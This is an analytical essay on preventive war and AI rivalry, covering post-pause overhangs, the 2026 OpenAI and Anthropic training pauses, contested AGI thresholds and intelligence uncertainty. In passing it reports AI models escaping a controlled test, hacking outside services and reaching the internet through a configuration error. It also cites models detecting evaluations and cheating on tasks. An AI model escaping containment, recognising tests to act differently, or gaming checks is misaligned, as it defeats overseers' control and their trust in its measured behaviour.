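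The history of other technologies is mildly reassuring. The AI Impacts study *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked for cases where work on a technology paused, the things it depended on kept improving, and a jump followed, but it found none. A reader replied that many technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by computing power, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses.

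The strongest reply to the overhang argument is that finding new methods also takes hardware. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power make it harder to discover efficiency gains as well as to use them. On this view, a laboratory that can't do large runs won't come out of a pause with many proven methods. It may have promising ideas that it has tested only at small scale, and some of them will fail. Cunningham and colleagues read the same evidence differently. They suggest that researchers may have found methods that work at large scale because they were scaling up, and that researchers stuck with fixed hardware might look for different methods and find them.

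The size of any jump after a pause depends on what the pause forbids. Suppose that chips and methods each normally make training a little over three times as effective every year, or tenfold together. If a one-year pause stops only the largest runs, as much as a tenfold gain could accumulate. If it also stops research on methods, the gain is about threefold, and if A can't add chips either, almost no gain accumulates.

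### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, held back training in 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to reach the internet. Anthropic said no incident prompted its delay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and then announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

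| Pause | What stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | Smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, ending on 1 October | Security tests in which AI agents tried to escape |
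| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Smaller-scale research |

The 2026 pauses were all short. At tenfold progress a year, a six-week pause could store up a gain of about 30%, a two-week pause about 9% and an 11-day pause about 7%. Nobody could distinguish gains of that size from the ordinary differences between successive models, so these pauses can't settle the argument about overhangs.

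OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but doesn't put a number on the delays. OpenAI's new monitoring will keep using some of its chips after the pause. The company estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs in September, after it had restarted the large one. The pretraining figures that OpenAI later published don't help measure the effect of the pauses, which mostly concerned reinforcement learning, a later stage of training.

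Less is known about Anthropic's delay. Amodei admits that smaller-scale research will make up part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and he says the company will wait longer if its security isn't good enough by January. TechTrenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asks whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages anyway.

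There is some evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already told investors, in its stock market filing of 26 October, that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect the weights from theft. TechTrenches concedes that a false statement in a filing carries legal risk. The stated reason also matters for the balance between countries, because if the delay makes theft less likely, Anthropic is giving up six weeks to close off one of the quickest ways for a follower to catch up.

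It is unclear whether China gained those six weeks. If Chinese laboratories kept up their pace while the American ones stood still, an eight-month lead would shrink to about six and a half. ChinaTalk thinks the lead would shrink less because Chinese companies learn partly from American models. It estimates that China would trail by 13 or 14 months without them. If American companies kept training but waited longer to release finished models, Chinese companies would have fewer new models to copy, and the true gap might not shrink at all.

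Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is far too short for the United States to do that alone. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. A delay that only the company can confirm is a weak signal of that, because officials in Beijing would have to judge from the public blog post and stock market filing whether A's chips were idle or busy with something else.

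## Why gradual progress may leave no clear moment to act

Even if B's officials could see everything in A's laboratories, including what each chip was running, they might not know when to act. If A's AI improves a little every month, no month looks very different from the one before. B's leaders would have to explain why they were risking a war in June when they hadn't in May.

### How small steps add up

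Suppose A will reach a decisive advantage in 20 equal steps, and B loses 5 units at each step. As in the earlier example, interfering carries an expected loss of 20 units for B and has an 80% chance of working. It can stop later steps but can't undo earlier ones.

If B considers only the latest step when deciding whether to attack, it expects an attack to save 4 units but lose 20, so it does nothing. It can make the same decision 20 times and end up losing all 100 units. Attacking before the first step would also have lost 20 units, but it would have saved 80 on average.

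Even careful leaders who count the steps still to come may have reason to wait. If B attacks at the start, its expected loss is 40 units: 20 from interfering, plus a 20% chance of losing 100. If it waits for one more step, it loses 5 units for certain, but A's progress might level off and make an attack unnecessary. Waiting is better if B sees more than about a 10% chance that the next step will be A's last. A government that always put that chance at one in five would wait every time. After 15 steps, only 25 units would still be at stake, and B would no longer gain anything by attacking.

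In Powell's model, by contrast, both states foresee the whole shift in power, so a patient B may fight to prevent it even if each step is small. Gradual progress protects A only if B's leaders doubt that it will continue or can't agree on which step they should refuse to accept.

### Lines that both sides can recognise

A government can try to avoid this problem by drawing a line in advance and threatening to respond if its rival crosses it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argued that such limits have to be "qualitative and discrete, rather than quantitative and continuous". Rivals often have to settle on a limit without discussing it, so each has to guess which one the other will recognize. A national border works well because there is usually no other obvious place to stop, so an army that has gone ten miles past it has no particular reason to stop there.

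Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), a blog post of extracts from Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, includes his example of poison gas in the Second World War. Both sides could follow the simple rule of "no gas", but "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom.

Schelling also proposed a test in which several people separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons and win a prize only if they all write the same one. He predicted that people who chose simple, all-or-none limits would match others, while the rest would have few or no matches. If American and Chinese officials tried this with AI, their answers would probably differ widely. Laboratories crossed the simplest limit, no use of AI in AI research, years ago.

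Even a clear line may not stop a rival that crosses it a little at a time. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the term "salami tactics" at least to the late 1940s. Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader, claimed he had beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon ever larger parts of their own party, one slice after another. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, illustrates the method with a child who is told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with its feet in, then stands up, then starts to wade. Soon its parents are telling it not to swim out of sight.

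The method works because almost every commitment has some level of violation below which nobody would enforce it. No country starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. A rival can commit a violation just below that level, call it an accident if anyone resists, and treat it as a precedent if nobody does.

With AI, A can take the same series of small steps without trying to evade B's threats, because its companies improve their models to meet customer demand. A's government can then say sincerely that its laboratories are only doing what they did last year.

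Small steps also change the kind of threat B has to make, and B may not notice when the change happens. Schelling distinguishes deterrence, which discourages a rival from starting something, from "compellence", which makes a rival do something. A deterrent threat can stand for decades, but a compellent threat needs a deadline and has to specify how far the rival must go. While A is still short of the level that worries B, B can tell it not to go further. Once A has passed that level, B has to demand that A stop or go back by a set date.

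### Candidate lines for AI

B's ministers could choose from several possible lines, but each has a serious weakness:

| Possible line | Could B see A cross it? | Would both sides recognise it? | Could A dispute that it had crossed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A benchmark score | Yes, if A publishes the result | Unlikely, since each test covers only some abilities | Easily, by questioning how the testers ran it |
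| A level of automated research | Mostly not | Unlikely, since laboratories can count code, hours or decisions | Easily |
| A total of computing power | Partly, from buildings and power use | Perhaps, if they chose a round number | Less easily, if inspectors could check the chips |
| Declared AGI | Yes, if somebody declares it | No | Easily |
| A company's own danger threshold | Only if the company announces it | Unlikely, since the company defines it | Yes, by changing the test or the definition |

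The launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how easily people can dispute a benchmark score. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well AI systems handle unfamiliar, game-like environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the organisation's standard harness, the software that connects the model to the test. With another harness, which preserved more of the model's earlier reasoning, Astra scored 99.9%. If B had set its threshold at 80%, whether Astra had crossed it would have depended on which harness was used.

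The harness affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the better harness even with reasoning effort set to none. Many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with an older model's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also changed several of Astra's other published scores after the launch. An intelligence service that relied on the first day's figures could have misled its leaders about how suddenly AI had improved.

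At the same launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports. Three days later, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. The AI critic Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

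Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees with Huang's conclusion but says his post sounded more like marketing than measurement. It also argues that some of Marcus's requirements for AGI look more like requirements for superintelligence. ARC Prize said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh doubts that there will ever be a single test for AGI.

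Even business partners have struggled to make AGI a usable line. Under an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, Microsoft was to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows how the companies tried to define it:

| Date | What would count as AGI |
|---|---|
| 2018, OpenAI's charter | Systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work |
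| 2023, as reported later | Systems able to earn early investors about $100 billion in profit |
| October 2025 | A declaration by OpenAI that an independent panel of experts verified |
| April 2026 | No AGI test: payments and rights run to fixed dates |

The new terms from OpenAI (2026) make its payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". A date is a clear line because everyone can see it and nobody can dispute it, but B could not use it to judge how dangerous A's AI had become.

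A company's own danger threshold is more informative than a claim about AGI, because it concerns a particular ability. In 2026, for example, OpenAI called its models' hacking abilities critical when explaining why it was holding back development. But B would have to trust a company in a rival country to set the threshold honestly and announce when a model reached it. If the company expected the announcement to lead to a foreign attack, it would have a strong reason to say nothing.

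Automated research is closer to what B fears, since it could start a takeoff. But Delaney considers even self-improvement a fuzzy and continuous line. Suppose B threatens to act when AI does half of A's research. If A's models wrote 90% of the code while people chose every experiment, A could say that AI's real share was far below half.

A limit on computing power may be the most practical of these lines. Any specific number would be arbitrary, but Schelling thought that even a line of latitude could work where no natural boundary existed, because both sides could find it on a map. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP per training run might work for a similar reason, since a round number is easy for both sides to recognize.

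Delaney warns that the United States could increase its computing capacity and training runs so gradually that China would never see a clear reason to intervene. A fixed limit on computing power would also become less useful as methods improved. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls threefold a year, then after two years A could reach the level that worried B with a ninth of the computing power. B would then have to ask for a lower limit, and A could call that a new demand.

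### If AI matters through slow diffusion

These lines would matter less if no single advance could transform the balance of power. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI will be neither obvious when it arrives nor immediately important. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which was obvious once it exploded and soon changed world politics.

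Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason is diffusion, the process by which people put a technology to use. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to spread through the economy because businesses had to develop products, retrain workers and reorganise. They expect the same of AI, and argue this at greater length in *AI as Normal Technology*. They also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. On this view, B should pay more attention to what A puts its AI systems in charge of than to how well those systems do on tests.

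Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that a country's economy gains much more from using inventions well than from making them first. They estimate that China is at most 6 to 12 months behind the United States in AI models, but significantly further behind in cloud computing, digitisation and workforce training. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) likewise says that Washington is preparing for a sprint to AGI when it should prepare for a "diffusion marathon". Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, thinks the competition is both a sprint and a marathon. He would measure the marathon by each country's gains from AI minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption.

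If this view is right, B has little reason to attack A's laboratories. A's advantage would come from thousands of companies and government offices learning to use AI, and sabotaging one data centre wouldn't undo that learning. B would also have years to adopt AI itself, using models only slightly worse than A's. A slow decline could still give a very patient state a reason to fight. With the payoffs in the earlier example of a steady shift, a 20-year shift would give B such a reason only if it valued a benefit arriving next year at about 98% or more of the same benefit today.

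The argument is stronger for economic power than for military power, because hacking tools could change the military balance without being widely adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that they could be wrong about the self-improvement loop. They recommend early warning systems for the loop, and point out that AGI could arrive long before it or after it. So even if AGI is a poor threshold for B to watch, there may still be a dangerous change that B could miss.

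### Ways a line could still appear

Steady progress can have sudden effects. In the earlier example of a strike on 200 nuclear weapons, if A had a 95% chance of destroying each weapon, it would destroy them all less than once in 10,000 attempts. At 99% per weapon, its chance of destroying them all would be 13%, and at 99.9% it would be 82%. An improvement of less than one percentage point could therefore turn a secure deterrent into an insecure one.

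But B might not see this happen. It would know how many weapons it had, but not how well A could find them. A could therefore cross a real threshold without B having any signal to act. A crisis could also start over a meaningless threshold, such as a round number on a famous test.

Governments can also create a line by announcing one. In October 1962, President Kennedy declared that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western hemisphere as a Soviet attack on itself. Schelling thinks the declaration alone made full-scale nuclear war somewhat more likely if a single missile exploded. He argues that a country can't talk its way out of such a commitment without making its other promises less believable. B could make a similar declaration about AI. But a line drawn too low might force B to choose between a war it didn't want and a humiliating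 retreat, while A could take a line drawn too high as permission for everything below it.

A threat can also work without a precise line. Delaney notes that nobody knows exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down a Russian jet, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that none ever would. Schelling suggests that a country with ambiguous commitments may benefit from a reputation for occasionally being unreasonable. But without a precise line, A could provoke B by accident, especially if the two governments disagreed about what research was normal.

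B could reduce that danger by responding in small steps too. Delaney expects China to begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would show the United States where China's limits were and leave time to negotiate. Schelling gives a milder example from June 1945, when French forces had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans. President Truman stopped new supplies to the French army until it withdrew, which it did without a fight. Small steps like these don't need a dramatic trigger, so a lack of clear lines is a bigger obstacle to a missile strike than to sanctions or quiet sabotage.

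An incident could also trigger preventive action even if A's capabilities had hardly changed. Outsiders could recognise an event like the escape of OpenAI's models during a test in July 2026 much more easily than another month of progress. If A's AI broke into a hospital system in B, B's leaders might act on a fear they had held for years. Surprise can have a similar effect. Narayanan and Kapoor think DeepSeek's success in early 2025 shocked analysts because they hadn't realised how quickly AI capabilities spread between countries.

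### Prevention or delay

Without a clear trigger, B might never attack, or it might only attack later, when A is further ahead. The relevant cases support both possibilities.

China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 suggests that a state can act without a clear trigger. Schelling saw no obvious incident behind it and no sudden change in how the Americans were fighting. He thought China mainly wanted to stop them from conquering all of Korea. The example is imperfect because an advancing army is easy to follow on a map and China had tried to warn about the border with the North. But it shows that leaders can respond to where a rival is heading.

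Cuba is better evidence that gradual change can delay a response. In Schelling's account, the Soviet Union increased its involvement there in small steps for a long time, apparently without realising that American patience had a limit. By the time the United States responded, the dispute was about nuclear missiles. Germany also fits this pattern, since its generals watched Russia's gradual rise for years before an assassination led to war in 1914.

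Britain, on the other hand, let the United States overtake it without fighting. Like Russia's rise, that shift was slow and offered no obvious moment to act. The outcomes may have differed because Britain could tolerate being overtaken. So gradual progress seems most likely to prevent a war when the final gap is tolerable, or when the state that is behind uses the time to protect itself. If the gap keeps growing toward a decisive advantage, an incident may still trigger a war later.

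A longer window allows more time for an incident serious enough to cause a crisis. If the chance of one is 10% each year, the chance of at least one is 19% over two years and 79% over 15. But a crisis in the fifteenth year might be less dangerous, because B would have had longer to adapt.

The announcements about Astra did not start an international crisis, but this is only weak evidence that contested claims make poor triggers, because China may not have been looking for one. War on the Rocks, a website on security policy, has found little public evidence that the Chinese state regards an AGI breakthrough as a serious threat in the medium term. It describes Chinese policymakers as far more interested in putting AI to use, and suggests that they treat the competition as a marathon. A government with that view would let many small advances pass without protest. If it later decided that it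 was in a sprint, it would have to explain why the next advance was unacceptable when it had accepted all the others.

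## How uncertainty about a rival's progress affects the timing of crises

Suppose B's leaders do agree on a line, such as A's AI running all of A's research. They still have to guess when A will cross it. Suppose also that B's sabotage must start at least nine months before the crossing to do any good, and that B's leaders will accept at most a 10% chance of acting too late.

B's analysts give them an expected crossing date and a standard deviation, σ, which measures how far off that date is likely to be. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is a 10% chance that A will cross the line at least 1.28 standard deviations early. So B acts when the expected date is this many months away:

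9 + 1.28 × σ

B acts when the expected date is about 13 months away if the standard deviation is three months, and about 24 months away if it is 12 months. Greater uncertainty brings the crisis forward by nearly a year, although A's progress is the same in both cases.

The result depends heavily on how much risk of being late B will accept:

| Chance of acting too late that B accepts | B acts this far ahead if σ is 3 months | B acts this far ahead if σ is 12 months |
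|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 months | 37 months |
| 10% | 13 months | 24 months |
| 25% | 11 months | 17 months |
| 50% | 9 months | 9 months |
| 75% | 7 months | 1 month |

If B acts once it is 50% sure that action is necessary, the quality of its estimate doesn't affect the timing. If B needs to be more than 50% sure, because it would rather act late than act unnecessarily, uncertainty delays the crisis. Uncertainty hastens a crisis only if B fears being late more than it fears acting unnecessarily, which is plausible for quiet sabotage but much less so for a strike that could start a nuclear war.

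A state can also make being late less dangerous, and so become more willing to risk it. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast interview with Frelinger and Mueller, Mueller recalls that many people in the 1950s feared a surprise nuclear attack. By the late 1960s, both superpowers had forces that could survive one, and crises became less intense. Frelinger adds that leaders could then decide without feeling that a mistake would be fatal. Satellites also gave both sides better estimates in those years, but the survivable forces would have helped even without them.

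### Reasons to wait

The formula assumes that B's estimate won't improve, but it may if B waits. Suppose the expected date is 24 months away with a standard deviation of 12 months, and six more months of watching would cut the standard deviation to three months. B would then have about a two-in-three chance of learning that it doesn't need to act yet. But waiting the full six months raises its chance of being too late from 10% to about 22%. Whether waiting is worth that added risk depends on how much B would lose by attacking unnecessarily.

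Waiting helps B only if it improves B's estimate of its rival's progress. If B's analysts are just as unsure after six months, B has taken the extra risk of waiting without any benefit.

B's leaders may also doubt that crossing the line would be disastrous. If they think there is only a 30% chance that it would give A a decisive advantage, the chance of being disastrously late is 30% of the chance of being late. Keeping that risk to 10% gives these dates:

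| Chance that crossing the line would be disastrous | B acts this far ahead if σ is 3 months | B acts this far ahead if σ is 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13 months | 24 months |
| 60% | 12 months | 21 months |
| 30% | 10 months | 14 months |
| Below 10% | Never | Never |

A cautious state like this one will act sooner if it is unsure when the danger will arrive, but later or not at all if it is unsure about the danger itself. An intelligence report that A's progress is "uncertain" could therefore have either effect, depending on which kind of uncertainty its readers have in mind.

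*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that states would often have good enough intelligence about a rival to justify a war. It also warns that under MAIM, states would watch each other with near-paranoid intensity because nobody could tell when the critical moment had come, and that the result might be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Both claims can be true if states need much less evidence for sabotage than for war.

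More monitoring can also produce more false alarms. If B's analysts make a new estimate every month, and each estimate has an independent 2% chance of wrongly showing that A is about to cross the line, the chance of at least one false alarm is 38% over two years and 70% over five. Averaging the estimates would reduce mistakes, but a frightened minister might react to the most alarming one. This supports Sarah Kreps's worry, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, about a long ambiguous period before AGI.

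### Attacks on states that are not arming

In Powell's model, the shift in power happens whatever the two states do. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) instead lets a state choose whether to invest in weapons that will strengthen it later. If its rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing, and there is peace. If the rival can't see it, the state may be tempted to arm in secret, so that the rival finds out too late to prevent it. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence, and the state it attacks may turn out not to have been arming.

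"Known Unknowns: Power Shifts, Uncertainty, and War" finds that the more effective a preventive war would be, the more likely a state is to launch one against a rival that isn't arming, because a state with an easy and reliable way to attack doesn't need much evidence before using it. The paper's main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

*Attacking the Unknown Weapons of a Potential Bomb Builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) studies how the quality of intelligence affects this kind of contest. A similar but simple game shows why better intelligence might not make each attack more accurate. Suppose A decides whether to build a weapon in secret. B's intelligence service then reports that A is or isn't building, and B decides whether to attack. A gains one unit if it gets the weapon without being attacked, and loses one unit if B attacks, whether or not A was building.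 B prefers to attack if it is more than 25% confident that A is building.

In equilibrium, A builds just often enough that an alarm leaves B exactly 25% confident that A is building, and B attacks after some alarms but not all. If A built more often, B would attack after every alarm, and A would do better not to build. But A can't settle on never building either, because B would then ignore the alarms and A could safely start.

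| | Intelligence is right 70% of the time | Intelligence is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that A builds in secret | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Chance that B attacks | 32% | 8% |
| Share of attacks on an A that isn't building | 75% | 75% |

Better intelligence makes attacks a quarter as frequent. But three in four still hit a state that wasn't building, because A builds less often when B is more likely to catch it. With perfect intelligence, A would never build and B would never attack, as in Debs and Monteiro's case of visible investment.

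The game also reproduces their finding about effective attacks. Suppose the downsides of attacking shrink so much that B needs only 10% confidence that A is building. With the weaker intelligence service, nine attacks in ten hit a state that isn't building, and the chance that B attacks an innocent A rises from 24% to 26%.

AI fits this model less well than nuclear weapons do. A's laboratories are improving their AI openly, to sell it, so B already knows that A has a programme and wants to know how far A has got and whether it will stop. B would find it hard to tell a government that planned to dominate others from one that didn't.

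### Estimates of progress and the decision to fight

In *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012), Bas and Coe come closer to B's problem because they consider how near a rival is to getting a new military technology that could shift the balance of power. They find that when neither side has the technology yet, war is more likely if the two sides have unequal prospects of getting it, and if both expect a war once one of them does. B would therefore have more reason to act early if it believed that A would use AGI to attack B's programme. That is also the kind of preventive attack that Burdette and Demelash consider more likely.

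Bas and Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) models a state that can invest in nuclear weapons while a rival gets only imperfect information about its efforts and progress. The rival keeps revising its estimate of how close the programme is to success. It has little reason to fight while it thinks success is far off, and much more when it thinks success is near.

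A small example shows why it may make sense to tolerate a programme at first. Suppose that B loses 20 units if it attacks, which always stops A's programme, and 100 units if the programme succeeds. Each month A might succeed, or it might give up. If B waits a month, it loses an extra 80 units if A succeeds but saves 20 if A gives up. So B should wait as long as A is at least four times as likely to give up as to succeed. If the monthly chance of giving up is 4%, B should attack once the monthly chance of success rises above 1%.

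Many states have given up nuclear programmes, so waiting has often worked. Companies are less likely to give up AI research that earns them money, but progress could level off, which would help B in the same way. B acts on its estimate of the chance that its rival's programme will succeed, and if that estimate is too high, B attacks a programme that might never have worked.

*Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that use their own and their rivals' past and present capabilities to estimate how power will shift, whereas most models of commitment problems assume that states already know. Commitment problems can still cause war in this model, but less often than the older models predict. A state that suddenly gains an advantage is less likely to attack than those models suggest, because it doesn't know how quickly the advantage will fade.

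Suppose A has just pulled ahead. If B catches up next period, B's expected payoff from war will rise by 0.4, while fighting now would destroy 0.2. A would have a reason to fight if it were certain that B would catch up. But if A thought the chance was only 40%, it would expect a rise of 0.16, which is less than the 0.2 that fighting would destroy, so it would do better to keep negotiating.

This seems to contradict the opening example, in which uncertainty made B act sooner. But B was trying to avoid a small chance of disaster, while A is comparing averages here. Averages are a reasonable guide if a state can recover from a bad outcome. If B thinks A's advantage would be permanent, B has more reason to worry about the worst cases.

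Tests on past power shifts and wars support the model in *Peaceful Uncertainty*, but it is less clear whether its result would hold in a fast takeoff. A state that forecasts from past capabilities will expect steady progress to continue, so it may stay calm only because it hasn't noticed that progress has sped up. Uncertainty would then prevent conflict by causing that state to miss its window for preventive action.

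### Iran in 2025

Iran's nuclear programme is probably the best modern case of a dispute over how close a rival was to a nuclear weapon. Governments still disagreed after international inspectors had measured much of the programme for years.

The most quoted figure was breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, it was about a year. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60%, close to the roughly 90% used in weapons. In February 2023, Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, put breakout time at about 12 days.

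But a state also has to turn the uranium into a working weapon, and then find a way to deliver it. By June 2025, officials could describe Iran as weeks, months or years away, depending on what they were measuring:

| Source | What Iran would have | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Antony Blinken, US secretary of state, July 2024 | Enough material for a bomb | One or two weeks |
| Benjamin Netanyahu, Israeli prime minister, June 2025 | A nuclear weapon | A few months to a year |
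| US intelligence, as CNN reported in June 2025 | A weapon it could deliver to a target | Up to three years |

In 2025, officials disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a nuclear weapon. Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress in March that American agencies believed it had not. Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu said in June that Iran had recently taken steps toward turning its uranium into weapons. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to do so.

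Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites there on 22 June. President Trump dismissed Gabbard's assessment and said Iran had been very close to having a weapon.

Iran's short breakout time helps explain why Israel might not wait for proof that Iran has decided to produce the material for a bomb. If Iran could produce it within two weeks of deciding to, Israel might learn of the decision too late to stop it. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state in this situation attacks on the basis of ambiguous evidence because it fears being presented with an accomplished fact.

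Uncertainty about Iran's nuclear programme doesn't explain why Israel attacked in June 2025, because breakout time had been a matter of weeks for more than two years. But attacking had become easier, since Israel had damaged Iran's air defences in October 2024 and badly weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah in Lebanon. Israel could expect Iran to rebuild, so it had reason to attack before then, as well as before Iran could build a bomb. Better knowledge of Iran's intentions might have changed the decision, but the state of Iran's defences probably affected the timing more.

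The attack also made Iran's programme harder to measure. In a leaked early assessment, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the attack had delayed the programme by a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that the delay was up to two years. The IAEA estimated that Iran had held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the attack began, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors lost access to the bombed sites and could no longer confirm where the material was.

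In the formula from the opening example, suppose an attack delays a programme by 12 months but also makes it harder to observe, so that the standard deviation of the estimated date rises from three months to 12. The attacker must now act when the expected date is 24 months away instead of 13. Although the attack delays the programme by a year, it postpones the attacker's next decision by only about two weeks. B could have the same problem if its sabotage led A to move research to secret sites and stop publishing results.

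### Two mistaken gaps

During the Second World War, American and British scientists feared that Germany was ahead of them in building an atomic bomb. This fear helped start the Manhattan Project. In late 1944, an American mission captured papers showing that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb, but the project continued.

American intelligence made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. In 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, before even the CIA's earliest date.

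Estimating too narrow a range can be more dangerous than admitting ignorance. Suppose B's analysts report a standard deviation of three months when the true figure is 12. B waits until the expected date is 13 months away, thinking it has a 10% chance of being too late, when the real chance is about 37%.

In the late 1950s, American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief by boasting about missile production. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence reduced its estimate of the current force to 10 to 25 launchers. By then, the United States had already decided on a large missile build-up.

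Neither mistaken gap led to a preventive war, but both led the state that thought it was behind to build faster. That is also the easiest response for B, but it can bring a crisis sooner, because A may take B's new effort as evidence that A's lead is about to disappear.

### Measuring a rival's AI

B's estimate of when A will cross its line combines several errors. Suppose B knows only that A's unreleased models are between zero and ten months ahead of its public ones. If every value in that range is equally likely, the standard deviation is about three months. Suppose that unreliable tests add an independent error of four months, and that uncertainty about how fast AI will improve from now on adds 12. Independent errors combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

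√(3² + 4² + 12²) = 13 months

If perfect spying removed the first two errors, the total would fall only from 13 months to 12, and B could wait just over a month longer before acting. Most of B's uncertainty in this example is about the future, and A's own researchers share it. Even if A opened its laboratories to B's inspectors, it might still be unable to tell them when it would cross the line. Inspections would help more if they also showed whether research was accelerating.

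Measuring what a model can do now is hard even for people with access to it, partly because some models can tell when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, so its score could understate its abilities or make it look safer than it is.

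Models can also cheat by exploiting flaws in a test. In June 2026, METR's estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. If time horizons double every four months, those two figures are more than 18 months of progress apart.

Other tests give more consistent results, so someone might still be able to place GPT-5.6 Sol within 18 months of other models. METR's tasks are also too short to support an estimate as high as 270 hours. But METR could run the model itself, while an intelligence service judging a secret model from a few stolen test results might not know how the laboratory had scored cheating, or even that the model had cheated.

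A's public statements might not help B much in judging A's progress. A company looking for investors has reason to exaggerate its progress, while a government that fears an attack has reason to play it down. Khrushchev's boasts suggest that governments also exaggerate when they think it will frighten a rival into caution. B's analysts could hear confident announcements from A's companies and denials from A's government at the same time, and both could be misleading.

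### What states believe about the time left

Because B acts on its own estimate, researchers have started to study how beliefs about timing affect decisions. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a game about a U.S.-China race to AGI. The game is designed to explore when a competitor might use cyberattacks, military force or other means to slow its rival, either to keep a lead or to stop the rival from reaching AGI first.

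The game treats beliefs themselves as a possible cause of instability. One of its main questions is how players' expectations about the path and timing of AI development affect their strategy and the risks they will take. RAND presents its findings from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. A game like this can reveal considerations that a formula leaves out, such as a minister's fear of looking weak, but a few plays can't show how often real governments would attack.

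All six runs of the Two Moonshots exercise by Predd and colleagues began with reports from American intelligence agencies. Participants had the same intelligence, but their advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Their estimates differed, so some thought it was time to act and others didn't.

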